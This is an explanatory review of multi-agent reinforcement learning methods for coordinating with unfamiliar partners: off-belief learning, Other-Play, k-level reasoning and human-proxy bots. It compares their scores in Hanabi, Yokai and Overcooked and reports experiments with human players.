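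$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s),$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big),$$

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid s).$$

Here $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, $C(u)$ is the cost of saying it, and $\alpha$ determines how reliably the speaker picks the best words.

Suppose a speaker can use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. After "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of one half. With $\alpha = 1$ and no costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" or "square" equally often. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of

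$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6,$$

because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said so. The level-2 Hanabi player who hears "red" where "3" would have been more useful reasons in the same way.

People's judgements fit this model closely. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) asked 263 people to bet on which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions, which took into account how noticeable each object was, had a correlation of 0.99 with the average bets. This was partly due to easy cases, in which the word ruled an object out completely or left only one. Without them, the correlation was 0.87.

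Each off-belief level contains both a speaker and a listener. Level-1 Bob takes hints literally, like $L_0$, and level-1 Alice chooses hints for him, like $S_1$. Level-2 Bob corresponds to $L_1$. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) notes that researchers who study people usually stop after a few such steps. In both models, signals with no literal meaning stay uninformative at every step. If the light's "on" and "off" are each compatible with both a cat and a dog, the speaker has no reason to prefer either.

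The basic language model rewards a speaker for making the listener's belief accurate. Hanabi rewards players for points, and a move can change the game as well as convey information. A discard, for instance, recovers a token, loses a card and gives the partner evidence about what the player thinks is safe. Off-belief learning uses the game's rewards to value all these effects.

### When the belief network meets unfamiliar games

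The training procedure has a weakness at step 3. The belief network learns from games played by agents at one level, but agents at the next level use it in their own games. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, because random teams score close to zero while level-1 teams score about 20. The network therefore has to predict hands late in long games, which were rare in its training data.

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage in a harder version of Hanabi, with two lives instead of three. It also removed a check that normally rejects imagined hands contradicting public knowledge. The standard belief network then produced a possible hand on only about 83% of turns, and level 1 scored 16.71 in cross-play.

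Training the network directly on level-1 games would not solve the problem, because it would then learn what level-1 players mean by their moves instead of reading the moves as random. Cui and colleagues' remedy for a belief network of level $\ell$ is to change only the last move:

1. Play a real game with the policy of level $\ell + 1$.
2. At each turn, use the current belief network to draw a possible hand.
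3. Let a level-$\ell$ player make the next move from this imagined state.
4. Train the network on the resulting history and hand, then continue the real game with level $\ell + 1$.

The network thus trains on the positions it will encounter later, while the imagined moves still come from the policy it is supposed to assume. Its belief at each turn builds on its belief at the turn before. When half the training games were generated this way, the network produced a possible hand more than 99.5% of the time, and the level-1 score rose from 16.71 to 21.15. Cui and colleagues had changed the rules to make the problem worse, so the gain in ordinary Hanabi would be smaller. But even with the check in place, the two-life score rose from 20.17 to 21.05.

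The policy itself can also meet unfamiliar positions when it plays with a stranger. Cui and colleagues therefore trained each level partly in games with the levels just above and below it. In ordinary self-play, such partners could teach the agent new codes. Here the agent still reads their past moves as if the level below had made them, so it can see more kinds of positions without learning what these partners mean by their moves. The cross-play scores in ordinary two-player Hanabi were:

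| Level | Off-belief learning | With varied partners | With varied partners and broader belief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.31 | 21.61 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 23.72 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.22 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.24 | 24.30 |

Without varied partners, scores stopped improving after level 3, and by level 5 cross-play was 1.3% below self-play. With both changes, scores kept rising and the gap at level 5 was 0.16%. The first row also shows that agents trained to the same standard can average at least 21.6, so grounded play can score higher than the earlier level-1 result of 20.92.

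Cui and colleagues describe both remedies as rough approximations that don't converge to the exact solution. The belief training also assumes that the level-$\ell$ policy makes sensible moves in the imagined states. If those states differ too much from the ones the policy trained on, its moves may be poor examples of how level $\ell$ plays, but the belief network will still learn from them.

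## Results with people, other implementations and other games

Most of the cross-play scores so far come from two-player Hanabi, with agents trained by one team's program using different random seeds. Two firms that agreed on a training method would each write their own version of it, and their agents might also have to work with people. For Other-Play, the choice of implementation seems to matter much less than the kind of partner, which makes a large difference. Some methods produce agents that cooperate almost perfectly with their own copies but do badly with anyone else.

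### Different implementations of Other-Play

Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play in Yokai, a game in which players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then prepares or places a hint card, which narrows down the colour of the card beneath it. Either player can end the game when they think the cards are sorted, so they have to judge what their partner knows as well as where the cards are.

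Wolski and colleagues created 22 variants by starting from three kinds of neural network and two entropy coefficients, then varying settings that earlier research had found to matter for PPO, such as the learning-rate schedule, the number of hidden layers and how the network's weights are initialized. They trained each variant with eight seeds, for 176 policies in total, and dropped the 11 variants that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, including all those without memory.

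Among the remaining variants, agents averaged 4.89 points with agents from the same variant and 4.85 with agents from other variants. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, so a loss of about 0.3 points is still possible, but not a collapse like those seen with self-play agents in Hanabi. Researchers who compare only random seeds therefore probably don't overestimate Other-Play by much, at least in this game.

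The experiment covers one game, one learning algorithm and one method. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning or off-belief learning. The 22 variants were all based on a single team's program. Two firms working from a written description might differ on more than these settings, such as which relabellings count as symmetries. Dropping the weak variants is less of a concern, because a firm can measure self-play scores by itself and would probably discard a weak agent too.

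One variant shows why the number of seeds matters. Three of its eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. If every seed had played every other, those three would have been in 18 of the 28 pairings, and the variant would have looked much worse than most of its agents were. To avoid this, Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per variant when they estimated the error.

### Yokai and Overcooked V2

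The methods rank differently in Yokai than in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues quote these scores from the researchers who built the Yokai benchmark. They are for a version with nine cards and perfect memory, which spares the agents from having to remember the cards they have seen:

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (PPO) | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
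| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

In Hanabi, a high entropy bonus gives the best cross-play score, and off-belief learning beats Other-Play. In this game, Other-Play scores highest, although its lead over the high entropy bonus is within the margin of error, and off-belief learning scores clearly lower. Off-belief learning agents played poorly even with partners from their own training run, and their score dropped another 1.7 points with agents from other runs, when in theory it should not have dropped at all. Training must have fallen well short of the exact solution, perhaps because the belief network has to track hidden cards that move around.

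Pairs of people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games of a harder version, in which they had to remember the cards themselves. Other-Play agents failed to learn that version and scored 0 even with their own partners. Self-play agents also scored 0 in a version with 16 cards.

Other-Play helps agents only a little in Overcooked V2. Across the six kitchens that Chirra and colleagues list, it raised the average cross-play score from −17 to 15, while its average self-play score was 142. Two of the kitchens require partners to settle on a convention during the game, but Other-Play did little better in some of the others. In one of these, its agents scored 121 with their own partners but −9 with agents from other runs.

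Hanabi may suit these methods unusually well. Its rules require every hint to be true, so agents that avoid conventions still have a lot of reliable information. Its symmetries are also easy to list.

### Games with people

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with people in 2020. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. The shuffle can make a big difference to the score, so two people played each deck, one with each agent. Hu and colleagues also varied which agent came first.

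| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all three lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which this agent's team scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The teams tied on the other two decks. If the two agents were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about four times in a thousand, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. But the scores depend on letting a team keep its points after losing its last life. Under the published rules, the self-play agent's teams would have scored zero in 17 of 20 games, so they would have averaged at most 3.75, while the Other-Play agent's teams would have averaged at most 13.75.

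In cross-play, the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with other runs of its own method, and the Other-Play agent's group had averaged 22.07. That difference was only 1.08 points, compared with 6.6 points when the agents played with people. The self-play agent could evidently cooperate with networks very similar to itself without playing in a way people could follow.

The trial tested only one agent of each kind, and the two differed in more than their use of Other-Play. Hu and colleagues had trained the Other-Play agent with a faster system and picked it from a group of agents with four different architectures. They call the results preliminary.

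The Other-Play agent's score wasn't high compared with those of simpler programs either. Two rule-based agents, designed around how people understand one another in conversation, had averaged about 15 points in experiments with hundreds of human partners. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website hanab.live. These figures come from different players and conditions, so they suggest only a rough range.

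### Scores and preferences

People may dislike a partner even when they score as well with it as with another. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a rule-based program that averages 23.0 points with a copy of itself. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because it was the one designed for unfamiliar partners.

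Each of 29 people played three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied from person to person. After every game they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The agents' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood it. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the Other-Play agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

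This result is puzzling because SmartBot isn't designed to play with strangers. Bard and colleagues explain that it tracks what every player knows and assumes that its partner follows the same rules it does. But a person wrote those rules, so another person can probably guess the purpose of many of its moves. Experienced players would not expect the Other-Play agent's habit of using colour hints mainly to protect cards.

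Players who rated themselves as more experienced scored higher with SmartBot, but the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant with the Other-Play agent. Knowing how people usually play may have been less useful with a partner that played differently. However, the two correlations differ only slightly, and Siu and colleagues found no effect of experience in their fuller analysis.

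People also scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first. They were probably still learning the game or the interface, so an experiment with one game per agent, like the 2020 trial, may underestimate what a team could achieve. Twenty-nine people are too few to establish that the two agents are equally good.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and a wider range of agents. The researchers first measured how the agents played without people, then checked which measurements predicted people's opinions. Three of these measurements predicted people's preferences better than the final scores people achieved with the agents: how varied an agent's actions were, how well it cooperated with other AI agents, and a game-theoretic measure called strategic dominance.

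### Color Bot, Rank Bot and Clone Bot

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use programs in their place. Cui and colleagues tested their k-level agents with three such programs in two-player Hanabi.

Rank Bot was trained with Other-Play and usually names a card's rank to get its partner to play it. For example, if the red stack has reached 2 and the partner draws the red 3, Rank Bot gives the hint "3", and the partner is meant to play the card without knowing its colour. Color Bot does the same with colours. Cui and colleagues produced it by giving an agent extra reward for colour hints early in training. Neither convention favours a particular colour, so permuting the colours does not turn one into the other.

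Clone Bot is a human-proxy bot. Cui and colleagues trained it on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena to predict what a person would do next, a technique called behavioural cloning. After each pass through the data, they had the bot play 1,000 games with itself, and kept the version that scored highest.

| Method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
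| Other-Play | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| K-level, trained in sequence (level 5) | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trained together (level 5) | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| K-level, trained together (level 5) | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| K-level with a best response (SyKLRBR) | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |

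Other-Play agents scored 4.6 points more in cross-play than the k-level agents trained in sequence, but 4.5 points less with Clone Bot and almost 11 less with Color Bot. Agents that share a code for ranks do well together even if no one else uses it. The k-level agents had formed private codes with their own lower levels, but they still relied partly on the literal content of hints, which Color Bot and Clone Bot also provide.

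Off-belief agents did nearly as well with Color Bot as with one another, and much worse with Rank Bot. Fukushima and Puphal found a habit that would explain this, though in level-5 agents. When they broke down the difference between predicted and actual failures (their "convention gap") by situation, about three quarters of the level-5 gap came from cards that agents played immediately after a colour hint. These agents had in effect adopted Color Bot's rule that naming a card's colour means "play it".

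The agent trained as a best response to all the k-level agents was the most consistent, scoring between 16.59 and 17.62 with the three bots. Practice with partners of different strengths may have made it less dependent on any one code. It also had the highest score with Clone Bot, but by only 0.6 points over off-belief learning.

A low score with Clone Bot can result from Clone Bot's own mistakes. Behavioural cloning trains a bot to copy what people did in the positions they reached, so it may play badly in positions people seldom reach. A partner with unusual habits will lead it into more of these positions.

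### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues built more robust human-proxy bots and made them available as a public test. They started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players followed the H-group conventions, a large collection of rules and techniques that the site's community teaches. For example, a hint can mean that the partner should play a card or keep one they would otherwise discard, depending on which card it identifies. Players know different parts of the system and combine them in different ways, so their styles vary.

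Behavioural cloning alone produced fragile bots. In two-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all three lives 11% and 18% of the time, and in three-player games between 66% and 76% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued to train each bot by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from its human-like starting point. At each turn, training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \sum_a \pi_{BC}(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_{BC}(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}.$$

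$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO error, which falls as the bot learns to score more. $\pi_{BC}$ is the cloned policy and $\pi$ is the bot's current one. The sum is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the bot gives little probability to a move that the cloned policy favours. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the bot sticks to human play. Without the penalty, training produced policies that were weak or didn't work with human-like partners.

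The finished two-player bots averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and almost never lost all their lives. In human games they hadn't seen, each bot's first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, down 3 and 8 percentage points from before the extra training. The person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. They gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about the cards they played.

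To stop researchers from tailoring agents to the bots, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the bots on their own server. Anyone who wants to test an agent must register the experiment beforehand and gets a single run of 1,000 games. They also released 3,079 of the human games, so that others could try to learn from a small amount of human data. The two-player results included:

| Method | Human data | Mean score | Median score |
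|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a cloned policy | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play (PPO) | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Behavioural cloning | Released games | 2.12 | 0 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Dizdarević and colleagues used 36 self-play runs with four versions of each, and the result was no better than Other-Play. A large variety of partners apparently doesn't help much if none of them plays like the people the agent will meet.

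Other-Play's median score is 5 points higher than its mean, so it must have done well in most games and lost all its lives in many others. If the games it survived averaged about 20 points, it lost about three games in ten. Off-belief agents were much more reliable and beat every method that learned from the released games. But a best response to a policy cloned from the full collection of games averaged 22.59, so a lot of human data can still raise the average by another point and a half.

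The challenge also measures how well an agent predicts the moves people make in recorded games. An agent that gave all 20 actions equal probability would have an error (cross-entropy) of at most about 3. The error was 1.33 for off-belief learning, 7.81 for Other-Play and 12.60 for self-play. Other-Play and self-play agents did worse than guessing because they often gave almost no probability to the moves people made.

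The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training methods. Dizdarević and colleagues tested a self-play agent that came from a single run and had no memory, while their off-belief agent had memory and had already been trained by Hu and colleagues. They had no off-belief agent for three-player games, in which Other-Play averaged 12.87 and self-play 6.34.

### Near-perfect agreement with the wrong conventions

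In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues compared newer agents with the same human-proxy bots. They added a partner called Will-Hanabi, a program by members of the Hanabi community that follows the H-group conventions as written rules. They set it to use only the most basic level of the system. It averages 21.05 points with a copy of itself. The conventionally trained agents scored as follows, with a score of zero for any game in which the team lost all its lives:

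| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With human-proxy bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (PPO) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 (Q-learning) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (PPO) | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The high entropy bonus raised inter-seed cross-play by almost 9 points, but the score with the human-proxy bots fell by 2 points. The margin of error is large enough that this drop could be chance. Level-4 off-belief agents had the lowest cross-play score of the three methods designed or tuned for cross-play, but they did best with the bots by a wide margin.

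The standard errors help to explain this. The four high-entropy agents had nearly identical scores with the bots, with a standard error of 0.09 points. For ordinary self-play it was 1.54, because some runs happened to arrive at conventions closer to human ones than others did. The bonus removes this variation by leading every run to almost the same policy, but nothing in training makes that policy resemble the way people play. When two such agents play together, the game is nearly the same as self-play, so a high score shows that the method is consistent but is little evidence of how well they would play with strangers.

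Good cross-play is a minimum requirement for methods, not for single agents. One self-play agent may happen to suit human partners, but a designer can't rely on a method that produces a different convention in each training run.

The results for off-belief learning are harder to interpret. The level-6 agents agreed with one another more closely than the level-4 agents did, but scored almost 5 points less with the human-proxy bots. This may be because they went through two more levels, in which they could have moved further from literal play, or because they used a different learning algorithm. Chirra and colleagues don't separate these effects. The level-4 score also differs from the 21.04 in the original challenge, and the bots scored about a point higher with themselves in the newer tests, so scores are safer to compare within each study than between them.

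All four kinds of agent did badly with Will-Hanabi, even though the human-proxy bots learned from people who used the same system of conventions. The bots probably handle unfamiliar conventions better than Will-Hanabi does because, as Dizdarević and colleagues point out, they respond to the whole history of the game, including signs that the partner is using different conventions. A program with fixed rules interprets every hint by those rules, and two or three bad plays can reduce a good score to zero.

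Treating this as a failure at zero-shot coordination would be unfair, because Will-Hanabi's conventions are partly arbitrary and nobody could derive them from the rules of Hanabi. People who use them have read the same guide. An agent that hasn't read it does not learn these conventions by avoiding private codes of its own.

### What human-proxy bots leave out

Fukushima and Puphal examined more closely which conventions people and off-belief agents share. The convention gap was 26 percentage points for people. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. In situations both groups often face, people's play was about as close to level 2 as to level 5. This may be why off-belief agents do comparatively well with human-like partners.

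People and level-5 agents differed mainly in their use of hints that refer to a different card from the one they touch. About 4% of people's plays followed a hint to a different card, compared with about 0.5% for level-5 agents. Suppose Alice says "3" about one of Bob's cards when no 3 can be played yet. Players who know the finesse convention may take this to mean that Bob's newest card is the missing 2, so Bob plays it. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint to another card, the chance of failure based on the literal content of the hints was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed.

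Off-belief agents are unlikely to discover this convention. When a partner points at one card, a level-1 player infers nothing about the others beyond what the rules imply, so higher levels have no such habit to build on.

Fukushima and Puphal's clones, trained on human games, kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost the ones specific to people. A human-proxy bot with the same weakness would be easier for an off-belief agent to play with than the people it imitates. Dizdarević and colleagues' checks on their own bots might not reveal this weakness, because the checks average over all plays, and a convention that affects 4% of plays would barely change the average.

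The human games are not a random sample either. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4 points, with none below 13, while the completed hanab.live games that Fukushima and Puphal studied average 18.5. Both collections come from a community that teaches its conventions, so a bot trained on them is a poor guide to how an agent would do with casual players like those in the 2020 trial. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their bots in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

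## What the methods need from interaction, in training and in play

The agents described so far had trained extensively with copies of themselves or with other programs, but none had trained with the partners they later met. Some training methods also need things that ordinary play can't provide. An agent can still learn about a new partner during a game, but only if its training has prepared it to do so.

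### What each method needs in training

Hu and Foerster trained SAD on a single machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors. The machine ran 6,400 games of Hanabi at the same time for up to 72 hours, and the learner trained on billions of samples. Games ended after at most 80 moves, so even if a sample is only one move, a billion samples make up at least 12.5 million games. Two people playing 20-minute games would need more than 400 years to play that many.

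The methods differ more in what they need besides this practice:

| Method | Play used in training | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | Self-play, 6,400 games at a time for up to 72 hours | Partners that reveal their greedy actions during training |
| Other-Play | As much as the self-play method it builds on | A list of the game's symmetries |
| K-level reasoning, levels trained together | 24 hours, with one machine for each level | An agreed level 0 |
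| Off-belief learning | Games by the level below to train the belief network, then games at the new level | A simulator that can continue from an imagined state |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | Ordinary self-play | A suitable entropy coefficient |

Cui and colleagues list the need for simulator access as a limitation of off-belief learning that k-level reasoning doesn't share. Off-belief learning has to stop in the middle of a game, replace a player's hidden cards and find out what would have happened next. A k-level agent only has to play each game from start to finish and see what a player would normally see. Both methods still need a huge number of games, which in practice only a fast computer version of Hanabi can supply.

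The difference would matter for robots that practise in a real warehouse. They could train by k-level reasoning, though very slowly, because each robot only needs a partner to work with. They could use SAD if they were able to exchange messages during training. For Other-Play, the software could flip one robot's camera image and swap its left and right turns, if the building and the task were symmetrical. But the robots could not use a method that requires changing what is inside a sealed box halfway through a task and then running both versions.

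Training all the k-level agents at once is faster than training them one after another, but five levels take about 120 machine-hours either way. Off-belief learning can't get this speedup if each level must finish training before the next one starts. Chirra and colleagues list its series of levels and its need for a simulator as drawbacks.

### What recorded human games can replace

Recorded games show which conventions people use, which self-play can't reveal. But they can't replace practice, because they don't show how the partner would have responded if the agent had given a different hint. The designers therefore have to train a model of the partner on the recordings and let the agent practise with that model.

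The results from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge fit this division of labour. An agent that practised with a policy cloned from the released games did far better than a cloned policy on its own. Cui and colleagues mention that an agent could also practise through self-play, with a small amount of data from future partners guiding it towards the convention they already follow.

Cui and colleagues didn't train on human data and used it only to build Clone Bot, one of their test partners. They accept that imitating people is promising where there is enough data, but argue that it doesn't explain the principles that make people coordinate well. Designers who only want a good partner for people may not need that explanation, but to use imitation they would have to collect new recordings for every task.

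### Conventions that only play can settle

Some games start without a convention but last long enough for the players to settle on one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for no points. He then sees the number.

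If Alice uses a different letter for each number, she has 24 possible codes, all equally good under the rules. If Bob always reads the letters by one fixed code, he is right a quarter of the time, averaged over the codes Alice might use, and loses half a point per round, or 8 points in a game. If he always passes, he scores 0. If he passes only on letters whose meaning he hasn't yet learned, he earns about 13 points. He passes about three times, because he can work out the fourth letter from the other three.

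Bob doesn't need to retrain for this, as long as his policy has a memory and bases his guesses on what Alice has done so far.

Off-belief learning prevents this kind of adjustment. As Hayler and colleagues point out, an off-belief agent interprets the game so far as if its partner had acted at random, so it discards any convention the two have formed while playing. Bob could see Alice send "A" for the number 1 five times and still treat the next "A" as meaningless, so he would pass in every round.

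Other-Play allows adaptation during play, and its objective rewards it in games with interchangeable signals. Each relabelling lasts for a whole game, so Bob would meet all 24 codes in training and could earn points only by working out each one as he played. Training may still fail to find an adaptive policy.

### Adapting by further training

An agent could also keep training after it meets a new partner. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how quickly trained Hanabi agents improve this way by pairing each agent with new partners and continuing its training.

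They measured the results by adaptation regret, which adds up how far the agent falls short of the best response over the whole adaptation period:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J^* - J_t\big).$$

Here $J^*$ is the score of the best response to this partner, and $J_t$ is the agent's score at step $t$. Low regret can come from a good start or from fast learning. Suppose the best response scores 24 and there are ten measurements. An agent that scores 4 on the first two and 24 on the rest has a regret of 40, and so does an agent that scores 20 throughout.

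All the methods needed millions of samples to adapt well. A game of two-player Hanabi lasts fewer than 100 moves, so even one million moves make up more than 10,000 games. No person would tolerate playing that many games, and the public release contains less than a third as many human games.

Off-belief agents played well with one another from the start but badly with partners trained by ordinary Q-learning. In most cases, agents trained by independent Q-learning, which has no protection against private codes, adapted as quickly as the off-belief agents. Avoiding arbitrary conventions evidently doesn't help an agent learn a partner's conventions. Nekoei and colleagues explain that none of the methods had a mechanism for learning to adapt quickly, because the original training didn't reward it.

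The speed of adaptation also depended on ordinary training settings. Some, such as the number of parallel threads and stored games, affect how varied the training data are. Others, such as the learning rate and batch size, affect how the network updates. Better settings may therefore reduce the number of games needed, but that number would have to fall from thousands to a handful before this kind of adaptation could help a human partner.

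### Overcooked and the problem of unfamiliar positions

Agents can also fail with strangers because they have never seen the positions that strangers lead them into. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two bulbs, depending on the animal. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who trained with a random Alice, as a level-1 agent does in k-level reasoning, got a perfect score with every partner.

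Gessler and colleagues suspected that the original Overcooked mostly tests the same weakness, because both players see the whole kitchen and have nothing to tell each other. To check, the researchers trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more that started their training games from a wider range of states. They collected these states by pairing the agents with one another and saving every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it couldn't learn the others' codes.

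In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. It rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring. Unfamiliar positions therefore caused much of the shortfall in cross-play, but scores remained 44 points below self-play in Counter Circuit and 71 points below in Coordination Ring. This was a diagnostic test, and two firms that train separately couldn't use it as it stands, because each training run needs positions from games with the others.

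### Overcooked V2

Gessler and colleagues then designed Overcooked V2, in which players see only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes at random. Serving the right dish earns 20 points and serving the wrong one loses 20. In each of the six main kitchens, one player can see the recipe and the other has to cook or help without seeing it. The kitchens come in pairs that test different ways to pass on the information:

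- In the "grounded" kitchens, the informed player can pay 5 points to press a button that displays the recipe. As in the cat-and-dog game, a private signal costs nothing but a stranger may misread it.
- In the "demonstration" kitchens, the informed player can put the first ingredient in a shared pot, and the partner can add more of the same.
- In the "test-time" kitchens, only signals without a fixed meaning are available, such as where a player stands. The players have to work out a code from which dishes earn points.

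Suppose a test-time kitchen has two possible dishes and the players have time to serve ten. Two strangers with fixed codes score 200 if their codes match and lose 200 if they don't, for an average of 0. If the cook reverses their reading of the signals after a wrong dish, the pair scores 200 if their codes match at first and 160 if they don't. But if the informed player also reverses the signals after that mistake, the next dish will be wrong too. The players need to avoid both changing at once, much like two players who have just chosen different levers from an identical set.

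Chirra and colleagues collect the scores that Gessler and colleagues measured:

| Kitchen | Self-play agents: cross-play | Wider starting positions: cross-play | Other-Play: self-play | Other-Play: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 149 | 47 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 60 | 162 | 62 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 122 | 4 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | 121 | −9 |
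| Test-time, simple | −81 | −55 | 121 | −3 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −12 | 175 | −11 |

Starting from more varied positions no longer comes close to solving the problem, except perhaps in the first kitchen. In the test-time kitchens, Other-Play agents score well with their own partners but close to 0 with strangers, which is what two players with fixed codes would average. Other-Play's low scores in the grounded kitchens are more surprising. Agents there could succeed without any private code by using a button that always shows the recipe, but they hadn't learned to rely on it.

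### Working out a partner's strategy during play

One way to train an adaptive agent is to pair it with many different partners so that it learns a best response to all of them. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, this worked less well as the number of partners grew. The agent learned one way of playing that did tolerably well with everyone, instead of learning to identify each partner's code. A fixed way of playing is much easier to find than a policy that remembers what each letter meant and acts on it.

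Ni and colleagues therefore divide the task. They first train a varied pool of partners. They then measure how similar two teams are by dividing their cross-play score by the average of their self-play scores:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{XP(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_A) + J(\pi_B)\big]}.$$

If two teams each score 20 on their own, their similarity is 0.9 when their mixed pairs average 18 and 0.1 when they average 2. An algorithm groups similar partners, and the designers train a specialist best response for each group. During a game, another network infers what the new partner is trying to do, such as fetching an onion. The agent then chooses the specialist for the group that the partner most resembles.

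This agent beat a single best response in the signalling game and in the original Overcooked, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners. But the designers have to define the possible intentions for each game and label them in the training data, and there may be no specialist suited to a partner unlike those in the pool. Gessler and colleagues also showed that success in the original Overcooked may depend more on handling unfamiliar positions than on understanding a partner's code.

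In a larger space, the partner may be out of sight for much of the game. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to estimate where its partner is and what the partner will probably do next. During training, the agent compares these estimates with the partner's actual position and actions, but during play it has only its own observations. SAD similarly uses extra information available only in training.

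Yang and colleagues tested the agent with 12 unfamiliar partners, each trained to prefer certain behaviour, and compared it with six other methods. It averaged 249.0 points on an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the next best method, and 125.8 on a ring-shaped layout, compared with 77.3. On a third layout, its lead of 1.4 points was well within the margin of error. Expected return symmetries, the learned relabellings that worked well in Hanabi, remove private codes but don't help an agent guess where its partner has gone. They scored only 101.0 on the open layout and 48.9 on the ring.

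### Policies that language models write as code

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues instead gave a language model the rules of a game in words and asked it to write a policy as a computer program. The model worked as a coding agent, so it could edit files, run its program and revise it. It had two hours and a graphics processor for test games, but no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

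The instructions said that the program would play with independently written partners and should "coordinate with them without assuming they use the same strategy". The model could test its program only in self-play, so the instructions described the self-play score as a useful check of competence rather than the goal, and let the model choose its final version by its own judgement. Each run started with a reworded prompt and no information from the other runs.

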